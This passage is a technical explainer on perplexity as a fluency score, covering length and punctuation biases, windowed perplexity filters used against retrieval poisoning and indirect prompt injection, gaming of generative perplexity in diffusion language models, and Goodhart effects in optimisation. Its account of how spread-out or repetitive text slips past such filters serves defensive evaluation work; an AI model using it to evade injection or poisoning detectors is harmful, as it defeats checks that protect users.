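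Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, report a perplexity of 17.21 for a Chinese sentence that translates as "Auntie: Don't be too tired". Putting a long piece of nonsense in front of it lowered the perplexity to 5.85. They attribute the drop to length, and suggest that dividing by the number of tokens favours longer texts.

Dividing by length can't lower perplexity on its own, because a longer text with the same average loss per token has the same perplexity. The nonsense also consisted of two nearly identical halves. Lu and colleagues appear to have scored it with a Chinese version of RoBERTa, a model that predicts each token from the words on both sides. If so, each half would have made most of the other easy to predict, including the first occurrence. Repetition may therefore explain as much of the drop as length does. Either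 way, the result is bad for a fluency judge, since adding nonsense cut the perplexity by two thirds.

Lu and colleagues used perplexity to choose between templates, short phrases that they added to a review so that a model could classify it as positive or negative. To remove the effect of length, they ran a pilot study on sentences of 14 or 15 words and kept all the templates about equally long. Perplexity then helped distinguish good templates from bad ones. On shopping reviews, a template with the words "very pleased" or "not pleased" had an average perplexity of 14 and gave 73% accuracy. A senseless template with the words "yellow black" or "green black" had a perplexity of 29, and the model did no better than guessing.

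Fixing the length makes scores comparable, but it excludes any text that needs to be longer or shorter. An alternative is to compare each text with the average score of natural texts of the same length. This would still treat many short texts unfairly, because good short sentences differ so much in perplexity that the average is a poor standard for any one of them. Neither correction prevents repetition, since a single word repeated twelve times would satisfy a twelve-token limit just as a sentence would.

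Small changes in punctuation can also raise perplexity, even though a missing full stop hardly affects how well a text reads. When Wang and colleagues removed only the final punctuation mark from each passage, the mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280, and the change was largest for short passages. Removing all the punctuation raised it to 690. A few extreme scores probably influence these means as well.

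One likely reason is that a full stop at the end of a complete sentence is easy to predict. Take ten tokens with an average surprisal (negative log-probability) of 5 nats, where the full stop has a surprisal of only 0.5. Without it, the remaining nine average 5.5 nats, and the perplexity rises from 148 to 245. An optimiser can therefore lower perplexity by adding punctuation where it is predictable. Excluding all punctuation from the score would prevent this, but the score would then also fail to penalise missing commas and sentence breaks that readers need.

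### Averaging over a whole text

A single score for a long text can conceal a short passage of gibberish. Suppose that a text contains 180 ordinary tokens at 2 nats each, followed by 20 odd ones at 7 nats. The average cost is

$$\frac{180\times 2+20\times 7}{200}=2.5$$

This corresponds to a perplexity of about 12. The ordinary part alone has a perplexity of 7.4, and the odd part about 1,100. A reader who reached the last 20 tokens would notice the change immediately, but the overall perplexity is far lower than the 187.9 of the good sentence about Nero.

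If the number of gibberish tokens stays at 20 and the text grows to *n* tokens, the average loss per token is 2 + 100/*n* nats. At 1,000 tokens the perplexity is 8.2, close to the 7.4 of clean text, even though someone who reads it all still encounters the same 20 gibberish tokens.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found whole-text perplexity ineffective for detecting planted text in document collections. Its method splits each text into two chunks and uses the higher of their perplexities. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a method for detecting manipulated text in AI-generated rankings, averages GPT-2 token probabilities in separate windows of ten tokens and rejects the text if the worst window exceeds a threshold. It scores only the first 1,024 tokens, so this check would miss gibberish after that point.

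The size of the window matters a great deal. This is what the highest-scoring window would show in the 200-token example:

| Window | Average cost in the worst window | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 2.5 nats | 12 |
| 100 tokens | 3 nats | 20 |
| 50 tokens | 4 nats | 55 |
| 20 tokens | 7 nats | 1,097 |
| 10 tokens | 7 nats | 1,097 |

The result for 20-token windows depends on the odd passage filling a window exactly. If the passage were split evenly between two windows, each would average 4.5 nats, a perplexity of only 90. Ten-token windows avoid this problem because any run of 20 tokens contains at least one complete window.

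### False alarms in short windows

Short windows are more likely to flag natural text, because one unfamiliar name can account for much of the average. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that computer code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity, and that no single threshold and window size may suit every topic. A window filter can therefore penalise a helpful answer for including a link.

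Scoring a text by its worst window makes this more serious as texts get longer. Thompson and colleagues' twelve-token extracts averaged 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so a threshold of 7 nats is three standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, about one natural extract in 750 would exceed that threshold.

That seems acceptable for a single window, but a text of 1,200 tokens contains 100 windows. If their scores were independent, about one natural text in eight would have at least one window above the threshold. The true figure could be higher, because scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, or lower, because windows inside a longer text are easier to predict from the context before them, which the isolated extracts lacked. But a threshold that works for short messages will reject long documents more often, even if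 they are just as well written.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* sets its threshold from a high percentile of the scores in a reference set, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. This controls the number of false alarms on texts like those in the set, but not on other kinds of text, such as code when the set contains only prose.

Windows also don't fully solve the original problem. If the 20 unusual tokens in the example were spread evenly, every ten-token window would contain one of them and average 2.5 nats per token. The worst window would have a perplexity of 12, the same as the whole text. Shorter windows would detect more of these tokens, but a one-token window would flag every rare word.

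Taking the highest window score also fails to catch repetition, because repeated text has low perplexity in almost every window. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* explicitly treats low scores as no cause for concern. Setting a minimum perplexity for each window would catch many repetitive passages, but it would also reject familiar quotations, standard legal clauses and repeated song choruses.

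## Generative perplexity in diffusion language models

Researchers can over-optimise text against a fluency judge without running a search program, by keeping the methods whose output scores well. This happened with diffusion language models, which papers ranked by the perplexity of their output under GPT-2. In 2024 a group of researchers traced an apparent lead over ordinary language models to a rounding error.

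### Why an outside model scores the samples

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with noise or a row of blanks and updates many positions at each step, so it could in principle finish a text in fewer steps than the text has tokens. The common masked version gradually replaces blanks with tokens.

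Researchers compare autoregressive models by their perplexity on human-written text, which they calculate from the probability each model gives that text. For a diffusion model, this probability is a sum over every series of intermediate steps that could have produced the text, and there are too many to add up. Researchers can calculate bounds on it, but the bounds are looser for some models than for others.

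They therefore have the diffusion model write *N* texts of *n* tokens each and compute the perplexity of those samples under a fixed outside model *R*. This is the generative perplexity:

$$\mathrm{GenPPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log R\left(x^{(i)}_j\mid x^{(i)}_{<j}\right)\right)$$

The outside model that scores fluency is usually GPT-2 Large. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, attribute this choice to the training data. Academic groups typically train models of about 150 million parameters on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, so GPT-2 Large is a reasonable stand-in for the distribution of that data.

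### Entropy plus divergence

Let *G* be the distribution of the generator's samples. The average negative log-probability of a sample under the judge splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\log R(x)]&=\sum_x G(x)\log\frac{1}{G(x)}+\sum_x G(x)\log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}\\&=H(G)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)\end{aligned}$$

Dividing by the text length and taking the exponential gives the generative perplexity. *H*(*G*) is the entropy of the generator, or how varied its texts are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the generator's distribution is from the judge's, and is zero only when they are identical. A lower generative perplexity can therefore mean that the generator's distribution has moved closer to the judge's, or just that its texts have become less varied.

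Log perplexity on human text is also the sum of an entropy and a divergence, but the entropy is that of the human text, which is the same for every model. Only the divergence differs between models, so a lower score does mean a better model.

The lowest possible average negative log-probability is −log *R*(*x*\*), where *x*\* is the most probable text under the judge *R*. A generator that always writes *x*\* reaches this minimum. One that reproduces *R* perfectly has zero divergence from it but scores the entropy *H*(*R*), which is worse unless all texts are equally probable under *R*. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) also shows that the score of a generator that mixes the two behaviours improves steadily as it writes *x*\* more often.

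In the toy language where "red" has probability 0.8, a generator that samples from the judge has a generative perplexity of 1.89, while one that writes only "red" gets a better score of 1.25.

The divergence is also an average over texts that the generator writes, so it does not directly penalise a model that never produces a recipe or a news report.

### A rounding error that looked like progress

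Several papers had reported that masked diffusion models beat autoregressive ones on generative perplexity with enough sampling steps. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that perplexity kept falling as they added steps. At around 50,000 steps it fell below 15, lower than the score of about 17 for human text from OpenWebText. But when they read the samples, one was repetitive, beginning "From lane lane lane lane lane lane lane on the right lane".

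In theory, more steps should have reproduced the model's distribution more faithfully, so Zheng and colleagues suspected the code. To draw a token, the programs added random noise to the log-probability of each candidate and picked the highest total. An improbable token was picked when its noise happened to be very large. But the programs used 32-bit numbers, which could not represent the values close to 1 that would produce noise above 16.6, so improbable tokens were picked too rarely. This had much the same effect as lowering the temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens more strongly.

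Zheng and colleagues confirmed the cause by switching to 64-bit numbers and then artificially imposing the old limit on the noise. They generated eight texts in each condition.

| Sampling | Generative perplexity | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the noise limited | 29 | 5.12 |

Eight texts are too few to give exact values, but the fourfold difference disappears and returns with the limit, which leaves little doubt about the cause. In a larger comparison with 64-bit sampling, the masked diffusion models had a generative perplexity of around 100, while autoregressive models with the same architecture and training data scored below 40.

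Nobody introduced the error to improve the score, but somebody would probably have looked for a bug much sooner if the error had made perplexity four times higher.

### Token entropy as a safeguard

Researchers began to report token entropy (also called unigram entropy) beside generative perplexity in order to catch repetitive text. If *p̂*(*w*) is the share of a text's tokens that are *w*, the token entropy of the text is

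$$\hat H(x)=-\sum_w \hat p(w)\log \hat p(w)$$

*Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) follows the usual practice of plotting perplexity under GPT-2 Large against token entropy averaged over the samples. Token entropy is zero for a text that repeats one token and log *k* for a text that uses *k* tokens equally often. Pynadath and colleagues measured an average token entropy of 5.43 nats on OpenWebText, with half of the texts between 5.37 and 5.55.

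This would have exposed the text about lanes, but smaller differences in entropy still distort comparisons. If the generator's entropy falls by δ nats per token while its divergence from the scoring model stays the same, the perplexity is multiplied by *e*^(−δ). A drop of 0.3 nats therefore lowers perplexity by 26%. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models and could reverse their ranking by changing the temperatures between 0.875 and 1. They describe the resulting token entropies as within about 0.3 nats of each other, although the entropies they report for one setting differ by up to 0.8 nats.

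A more serious problem is that token entropy differs from *H*(*G*), the entropy in the formula for generative perplexity. *H*(*G*) depends on how much whole texts differ from one another, while token entropy depends on how varied the vocabulary is within each text. A generator that always writes the same article can have high token entropy even though *H*(*G*) is zero.

In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 512 passages from OpenWebText, kept those with above-average token entropy, and made 512 copies of the one with the lowest perplexity. The copies had a generative perplexity of 6.43 and a token entropy of 5.74, compared with 15.14 and 5.44 for a collection of different real texts. By the usual reading of these two numbers, the copies were more fluent and more diverse.

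### Why three texts are enough

A generator that produces only a few texts can still have ordinary generative perplexity and average token entropy. Jiang and colleagues prove that for any generator of fixed-length texts, there is another that produces at most three of the first one's texts and has exactly the same values of both.

For any generator, there is another that produces only three texts and has the same two scores. Each possible text can be treated as a point on a graph, with its negative log-probability per token on one axis and its token entropy on the other. A generator's two scores are the weighted average of its points, so they lie inside the outline around all of them. Any position inside that outline is also inside, or on the edge of, a triangle with three of the texts at its corners, so some weighting of those three texts gives the same average. More samples would estimate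 the two scores more precisely, but the scores still would not distinguish the original generator from the one with three texts.

*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves a related result, that two texts are enough to reach the best attainable scores, because these scores lie on the edge of the outline. A generator that alternated between two fluent documents with a wide vocabulary could therefore achieve the lowest perplexity at a required token entropy.

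Any method that scores texts one at a time and averages the results has this problem, even with a better judge. Even with perfectly reliable human ratings, a generator could get the highest possible average by repeating its best-rated text.

Duplicate detection does not help much either. Jiang and colleagues varied only the names and numbers in one article to produce 512 different texts that agreed at 986 of their 1,024 positions. In a larger version of the test, such texts had a perplexity of 5.5. Another collection contained 205 texts that each repeated a passage and 307 texts stitched together from unrelated sources. Repetition lowered token entropy and stitching raised it, so the average was 5.437 nats, almost the same as the 5.443 of real text, while perplexity was 25% lower than for real text.

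### Word lists that outscore trained models

Jiang and colleagues started from human prose. Franca and Tong got competitive scores from text that was never coherent, using four generators with no trained parameters and no access to the judge:

- Top-*k* draws each token independently from the *k* most common tokens in the training data.
- Mirror draws the first half of a text in this way and then copies it.
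- Periodic lists the *k* most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when it reaches the end.
- Phrase bank joins common five-token phrases at random.

The following results are for 1,024-token texts modelled on OpenWebText. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of texts resembles real ones, with 1 as the best value.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
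| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic, *k* = 400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| Mirror, *k* = 5,000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

The Periodic text opens with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and", and is the same every time. Its low perplexity presumably comes from repetition, which a model that can copy from earlier in the text can predict easily. The 400-token list runs about two and a half times in 1,024 tokens. If the repeated tokens have a loss of 0.1 nats each, the first pass could average 7.5 nats per token, a perplexity of about 1,700, and the whole text would still score 19.6. With shorter lists, Franca and Tong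 got perplexities between 4.7 and 7.1, well below that of human text, at token entropies that matched those of trained models.

Top-*k* and Phrase bank are less convincing examples because their token entropies are far below those of every trained model in the comparison, so the usual safeguard would have flagged them. Periodic and Mirror pass both checks.

Trained models can drift in the same direction. CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity of the twelve trained models, but the worst average rank on six measures of similarity to real text. As it took more steps, its perplexity fell below that of human text while its samples became more alike. ELF-B, a related model, also reached a lower perplexity than human text, but by repeating itself more within each sample.

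Generative perplexity is still of some use for comparing trained models. Its ranking of the twelve had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from Nemotron, a large language model that Franca and Tong asked to compare pairs of texts. Nine people also compared 35-word openings from the same models, making 300 usable judgments. The correlation with their ranking was 0.67 for Nemotron and, calculated from the published figures, 0.66 for generative perplexity. Most of the disagreement comes from CoBit-M, which people ranked ninth. These values are rough because there are only twelve models, and people who read only a short opening can't see a loop that starts later or notice that one sample is identical to the next. But the correlations suggest that the score tracks fluency when nobody has built a generator to exploit it.

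### Replacement metrics

Pynadath and colleagues propose keeping both of the usual metrics, perplexity and token entropy. They vary each model's temperature and plot one metric against the other, so that researchers can compare the curves at the same entropy. This removes the advantage of choosing a lower temperature. It depends on the assumption that a generator with higher token entropy also has higher *H*(*G*), which is plausible for similar models at different temperatures but false for Periodic. At the token entropy of average human text, a repeated word list would have lower perplexity than all the models they tested.

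Subtracting *H*(*G*) to leave only the divergence would be more direct, but nobody can estimate *H*(*G*) from a practical number of samples. In a sample of 1,024 long texts, nearly all are usually different, so a simple estimate gives log 1,024, or about 6.9 nats, whether the model can write a million texts or many billions. The divergence would also not account for kinds of text that the model never writes.

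Franca and Tong considered a substitute that looks at one position at a time. They measured how much the token at that position varies between samples, averaged this over all positions to get *H*ₚₒₛ, and divided the perplexity by its exponential. For texts of length *L*, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{GenPPL}}{\exp(H_{\mathrm{pos}})}=\exp\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)-\mathrm{TC}}{L}\right)$$

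TC, the total correlation, measures how strongly the positions in a text depend on each other. The adjustment doesn't help Periodic, because its tokens never vary between samples. It does help Mirror, because copying half of the text makes the positions strongly dependent. Mirror's adjusted score was better than that of any trained diffusion model in the comparison.

Other metrics compare a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones, so they can detect missing variety. MAUVE groups the texts by their internal representations in GPT-2 Large and compares how the two collections are spread over the groups. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on 128-token texts, MAUVE fell from 0.960 to 0.004 when one passage replaced the whole collection. But it only fell to 0.958 when they overwrote 13 tokens in the middle of every text with tokens from another source. Generative perplexity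 rose from 26 to 44 in that test, so it detected the local damage better. MAUVE also fell to 0.073 when the only change was doubling the spaces between words, and Franca and Tong found that it gives higher scores when researchers use fewer samples.

Jiang and colleagues propose Kernel Text Discrepancy, which also uses GPT-2 Large's internal states but keeps more detail about each text. The discrepancy between two collections of real text is near zero. A collection made up of copies of one passage scored 1.02, and the article with changing names scored 0.94. The mixture of repetitive and stitched texts scored only 0.029, about the same as the best trained diffusion models. Rare failures have even less effect, because the discrepancy depends on the square of their frequency. If 1% of a generator's output were gibberish and the rest perfect, the score would be at most 0.0002. Jiang and colleagues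 therefore recommend separate checks for duplicates, repetition and invalid output.

Franca and Tong's Jeffreys coding divergence does not use neural representations. They fit one compression program to real text and another to generated text, then measure how many extra bits each needs to compress the other's text. A program fitted to generated text will compress real text badly if the generator lacks variety. The diffusion model ELF-M had this problem. Its samples took only 0.05 extra bits per byte with the program fitted to real text, while real text took 0.18 extra bits per byte with the program fitted to its samples. The programs, however, use at most the previous two and a half bytes as context, so the divergence can reflect spelling and common letter sequences but not whether a paragraph makes sense.

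GroupEval, from Amin and colleagues, uses a prompted judge instead. The judge reads eight outputs from one generator, rates the quality of each and groups them by content, giving separate scores out of ten for quality and diversity. A generator that produces only two texts can score at most 3.3 for diversity. One that produces a hundred equally likely texts would be much harder to detect, because eight samples from it would all be different about 75% of the time. Amin and colleagues have not yet thoroughly validated the scores against human readers.

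None of these metrics can replace all the others. Franca and Tong recommend reporting several, including a language model's preferences, two kinds of entropy, and comparisons with real text based on different representations. The choice of representation matters more than the formula. When they changed the model that produced the representations, ELF-M fell from second place to ninth.

### Which published gains survived

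Later tests contradicted the claim that masked diffusion models had overtaken autoregressive ones. In Franca and Tong's comparison on OpenWebText, an autoregressive model had the best average rank on measures of similarity to real text, and it also had the lowest Kernel Text Discrepancy in Jiang and colleagues' tests. RePlaid, a recent model that applies diffusion to continuous representations of tokens, came second in both, so the newer diffusion models have at least come close. Plaid beat the autoregressive model on perplexity and in the human comparisons, but it has 1.3 billion parameters, far more than most of the other models tested.

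Results for the ELF models depend on how researchers ran them. With 64 steps, ELF-M had a MAUVE score of 0.862 and the highest human rating of any model. With 1,024 steps, Jiang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.3 for ELF, less than half that of human text, and a MAUVE score of 0.006.

The rounding error may still affect comparisons. Jiang and colleagues report a perplexity of 42.3 and a token entropy of 5.28 for MDLM, a widely used masked diffusion model from 2024. Amin and colleagues got 42.5 and 5.33 for the same model with 32-bit sampling, but 107.1 and 5.63 with 64-bit sampling. The close match with the 32-bit results suggests that Jiang and colleagues also used 32-bit sampling. If so, their scores for MDLM partly reflect the rounding error.

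Amin and colleagues then asked whether sharper sampling might sometimes help. Much recent work tries to make diffusion models write well in few steps, often through distillation, which trains one model to do in a few steps what another does in many. Amin and colleagues left MDLM itself unchanged, but lowered its temperature to 0.9 and deliberately returned to 32-bit sampling. With 64 steps, its generative perplexity was 41, compared with 107 for the standard sampler with 1,024 steps. In a separate comparison under GPT-2 Large, it scored 44.5 with 64 steps, better than the distilled model DUO did with any number of steps. Another distilled model, DiDi-Instruct, was ahead of MDLM with up to 64 steps, but not with 128 or more.

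GroupEval gave the sharper sampler higher scores for both quality and diversity at every number of steps tested. Lower perplexity alone would not have shown that the text was better, because token entropy also fell by 0.44 to 0.62 nats. Five judges all rated the sharper sampler's quality higher, although the difference was statistically clear in only 13 of 20 comparisons. The gains were also much smaller than one would expect from the drop in perplexity. At 1,024 steps, perplexity fell by a factor of almost five, while quality rose from 5.15 to 5.47 out of ten.

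Sharper sampling can help because a diffusion model chooses several tokens at once, independently of each other. If it fills in both words of a city name in the same step, it may write "New Angeles". Amin and colleagues illustrate the remedy with two binary tokens that should agree 70% of the time. If the model fills them in together in half of texts, where they agree 50% of the time by chance, and one after the other in the rest, they agree in only 60% of texts overall, even if the model's predictions are perfect. If a lower temperature raises agreement in the one-after-the-other case to 90%, the overall rate rises to the correct 70%. The generator's distribution is now exactly right, although its individual predictions are worse. Lowering entropy can therefore correct a generator's distribution or make its text less varied, and generative perplexity improves in both cases.

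DiDi-Instruct had lower perplexity than MDLM, but GroupEval did not rate it higher on quality or diversity. On the same saved outputs, DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower in all eight comparisons, whether GPT-2 Large or Qwen3-8B-Base computed it. GroupEval's main judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven of them and equal in the eighth, and rated MDLM more diverse in all eight. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole passages of sensible sentences, which keeps token entropy high while lowering perplexity. Each comparison used only 40 outputs per model. Amin and colleagues tuned the sampler only for MDLM and DiDi-Instruct, so DUO and the other models might improve as much as MDLM did if their samplers were tuned too.

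## Penalties, thresholds and the strength of optimisation

The harm from an imperfect fluency scorer depends on how extensively the optimiser searches and how much it gains by lowering perplexity further. A program that tries many thousands of candidates will probably find a weakness in the scorer, while one that picks the better of two sentences rarely will. The risk is greater if the program's formula keeps rewarding lower perplexity in text that is already fluent.

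### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is the strength of selection, and can be measured by how far the selected text's score lies above the average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 random candidates is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. The best score therefore rises slowly as the number of random candidates grows.

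A guided search gets much further than random sampling with the same number of candidates. With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used, their program tests 76,800 prompts in a run. Random sampling on that scale would reach a little over four standard deviations above the mean. To show how much more efficient their program is, they note that reaching 7.5 standard deviations would take about a trillion random draws (about 30 trillion if the distribution is exactly normal). They were measuring the effect on a model's internal state, but a search pushes the fluency judge's score in the same way whenever that score is part of the formula being optimised.

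### Four ways to use the score

A weighted penalty subtracts λ times the log-perplexity from the effect, so lowering the log-perplexity by one nat always counts as much as raising the effect by λ units. The optimiser gains as much from lowering it from 3 nats to 2, where text may be turning into repetition, as from 9 to 8, where gibberish is starting to resemble language.

A threshold accepts all texts below a certain perplexity equally, so the optimiser gains nothing by adding repetition to lower perplexity further. However, the optimised text will tend to have a perplexity close to the threshold, because stranger texts usually have stronger effects. Thompson and colleagues listed the strongest prompt with a perplexity below 100 for each of six neurons. Four of the six prompts had perplexities between 81 and 94.

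A strict threshold gives no guidance to a search that starts from gibberish, since all its early candidates fail. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, therefore penalise only the amount by which the log-perplexity exceeds a limit *c*, and increase the weight during the search:

$$L_t=f-\lambda_t\max(0,\log\mathrm{PPL}-c),\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-s(t-t_{\mathrm{mid}})}}$$

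Here *t* is the number of rounds so far, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the round in which the weight rises fastest, and *s* sets how sudden the rise is. Early in the search, the penalty for improbable text is small. Later, each nat above *c* adds almost λₘₐₓ to the penalty, but there is still no reward for going below *c*.

A band also rejects text that is too predictable, in line with the expected information hypothesis, and lower perplexity within the band gives no advantage. Graham and colleagues use a band of 3 to 9 nats, which corresponds to perplexities from 20 to about 8,100. But they apply it only when choosing which outputs to report. Their search uses a weighted penalty, so it may still move towards repetitive text that they later discard.

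In a frontier search, the program keeps the best text for each of several weights, and a researcher chooses among them afterwards. A text is on the Pareto frontier if no other text found so far is both more fluent and stronger in effect. This method can miss some good compromises. Suppose that three texts have effects of 0, 4 and 10 at 3, 6 and 9 nats. All three are on the frontier, but the middle one scores higher than the most fluent text only if the weight λ is below 4/3, and higher than the strongest only if λ is above 2, so no weight selects it.

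Thompson and colleagues list seven prompts on the frontier for the word "dog". The other rules would choose these:

| Rule | Perplexity | Logit difference for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 91 | 0.97 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 208 | 3.24 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6,718 | 4.57 |
| Threshold at 6 nats | 341 | 3.59 |
| Band from 3 to 9 nats | 6,718 | 4.57 |

The threshold in the table is close to the upper end of the normal range that Thompson and colleagues give for twelve-token text. The band selects a prompt that begins "canine not running" and continues with programming symbols, and its lower limit excludes none of the seven prompts. Graham and colleagues set their band for other models and for texts of up to 100 tokens, so this comparison does not test their results, but it does show that the position of the upper limit can matter more than the form of the rule.

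### How much of a selected gain is real

In the simple model of regressional Goodhart, a text's score is its naturalness *V* plus an independent error *X*. If both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected naturalness of a text with score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X=s]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,s$$

If naturalness and the scorer's error have equal variances, half of any gain in score from selection is a real gain in naturalness. If each has a standard deviation of one unit, the best-scoring of 1,000 texts scores about 4.6 units above average and is about 2.3 units more natural. Selecting from more texts continues to produce more natural text.

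This can fail completely if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this problem for reward models. They assume that the error is independent of the goal and has a tail sufficiently heavier than the goal's own, and prove that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

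In the limit of strong optimisation, the selected texts are no better than texts picked at random, because an enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error on a text of ordinary naturalness.

For example, suppose naturalness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the probability of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*³. For large *t*, the average naturalness of texts that score at least *t* is then roughly 3/*t*. It is about 0.3 for scores above 10, 0.1 for scores above 30, and 0.03 for scores above 100. If the errors were instead normal with the same variance as naturalness, a text that scored 10 would have an expected naturalness of 5.

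Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts by a chat model. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. These results suggest that reward models have light-tailed errors, but they are only indirect evidence about a judge that computes perplexity.

Light tails do not guarantee good results either, because a judge's errors may depend on how natural the text is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which naturalness is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exactly right about any text more than one standard deviation from the average, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the texts in between. Its errors average zero at every level of naturalness. Yet nearly all the extreme scores go to middling texts, because only those can have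 large errors. However hard the search selects, the average naturalness of what it finds levels off at one standard deviation. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at zero, but their assumptions give one.)

A fluency judge's errors almost certainly depend on the text in some way like this, because repetition lowers perplexity and also makes text less natural. The halving rule is therefore a poor guide at perplexities far below those of human writing.

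Unlike many other scores, perplexity limits how much a search can gain by improving it. No token has a probability above 1, so the average negative log-probability cannot fall below zero. A search that has reached 3.7 nats, the average for twelve-token extracts from the Pile, can gain at most 3.7λ more by lowering perplexity further. That is 0.37 units of effect when λ is 0.1, and 37 when λ is 10, which is more than three times the highest activation that Thompson and colleagues report for their "example" neuron.

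The bound rules out an unlimited fluency score, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But the bound does not usefully limit the loss of naturalness, because a single word repeated many times also scores between zero and 3.7 nats. A penalty that applies only above 3.7 nats would remove the incentive to go below that level.

Averaging also causes a problem in reinforcement learning, where developers usually penalise a model's average divergence from its earlier version. Suppose that one in a billion of the earlier version's texts earns a reward above 1,000, as it would with the 1/*x*³ tail. If the new model writes such texts once in a thousand attempts and otherwise writes as before, its average reward rises by at least 1 for a divergence of about 0.013 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards the divergence can be arbitrarily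 small. A fluency threshold applied to each text would reject a rare gibberish text, but a penalty averaged over many outputs can hide it, just as an average over one long text can hide a few gibberish tokens.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues call their frontier search Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). They did not want to fix the weight in advance, because the best balance varies between neurons and depends on how much oddity the researcher will accept. EPO uses eight weights from 0.1 to 10 at once, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale:

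1. It starts with eight prompts of twelve random tokens.
2. For each prompt, it computes the neuron's activation and the cross-entropy. It then uses gradients, which estimate how changes to the input would affect the combined score, to shortlist 512 tokens for each position.
3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one randomly chosen token replaced by a token from that position's shortlist.
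4. From the 256 variants, it keeps the best one for each of the eight weights. The same variant can win at several weights.
5. It runs steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it draws a weight at random, keeps only the best prompt for that weight and rebuilds the other seven from it.

The restarts make the results worse at first, but within about ten rounds the results are usually better along the whole frontier. Without restarts, the search easily gets stuck because it changes one token at a time. If a useful word consists of two tokens, inserting only one of them may make the text less fluent without increasing the activation, so the search never adds the second.

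Even with restarts, the result depends heavily on luck. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 overall, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts below 5 nats. A single run may therefore produce a frontier far from the best one available.

Thompson and colleagues compared optimised prompts for the "example" neuron with the 64 extracts that activated it most strongly in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4 nats, the prompts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 units more than the extracts did. The researchers also tried to align the model's internal state with 50 random directions at each of seven layers. EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens when cross-entropy was unlimited, but the scan did slightly better below 6 nats. Much of EPO's advantage over real text in that experiment therefore came from prompts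 outside the normal range of perplexity.

One prompt for the "example" neuron ends "the previous price (ie example, if". At 3.81 nats, the prompt is about as predictable as an average extract from the Pile, but hardly anyone would write "ie example, if".

Another prompt ends with "example f.ie." and has an activation of 7.43 at 8.02 nats, a perplexity of about 3,000. Thompson and colleagues think it probably works by triggering both the parts of the model that respond to "example" and those that respond to "i.e." A threshold at 6 nats would have excluded this prompt, and with it a clue to how the neuron works, so a strict fluency limit is not always desirable.

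However, a strong activation did not require the odd phrase. A prompt that ends "so for example" reached 7.34 at only 3.48 nats, and would have beaten the "f.ie." prompt at all eight weights. The "f.ie." prompt presumably comes from a run in which the search had produced nothing as good.

### What a fluency penalty costs

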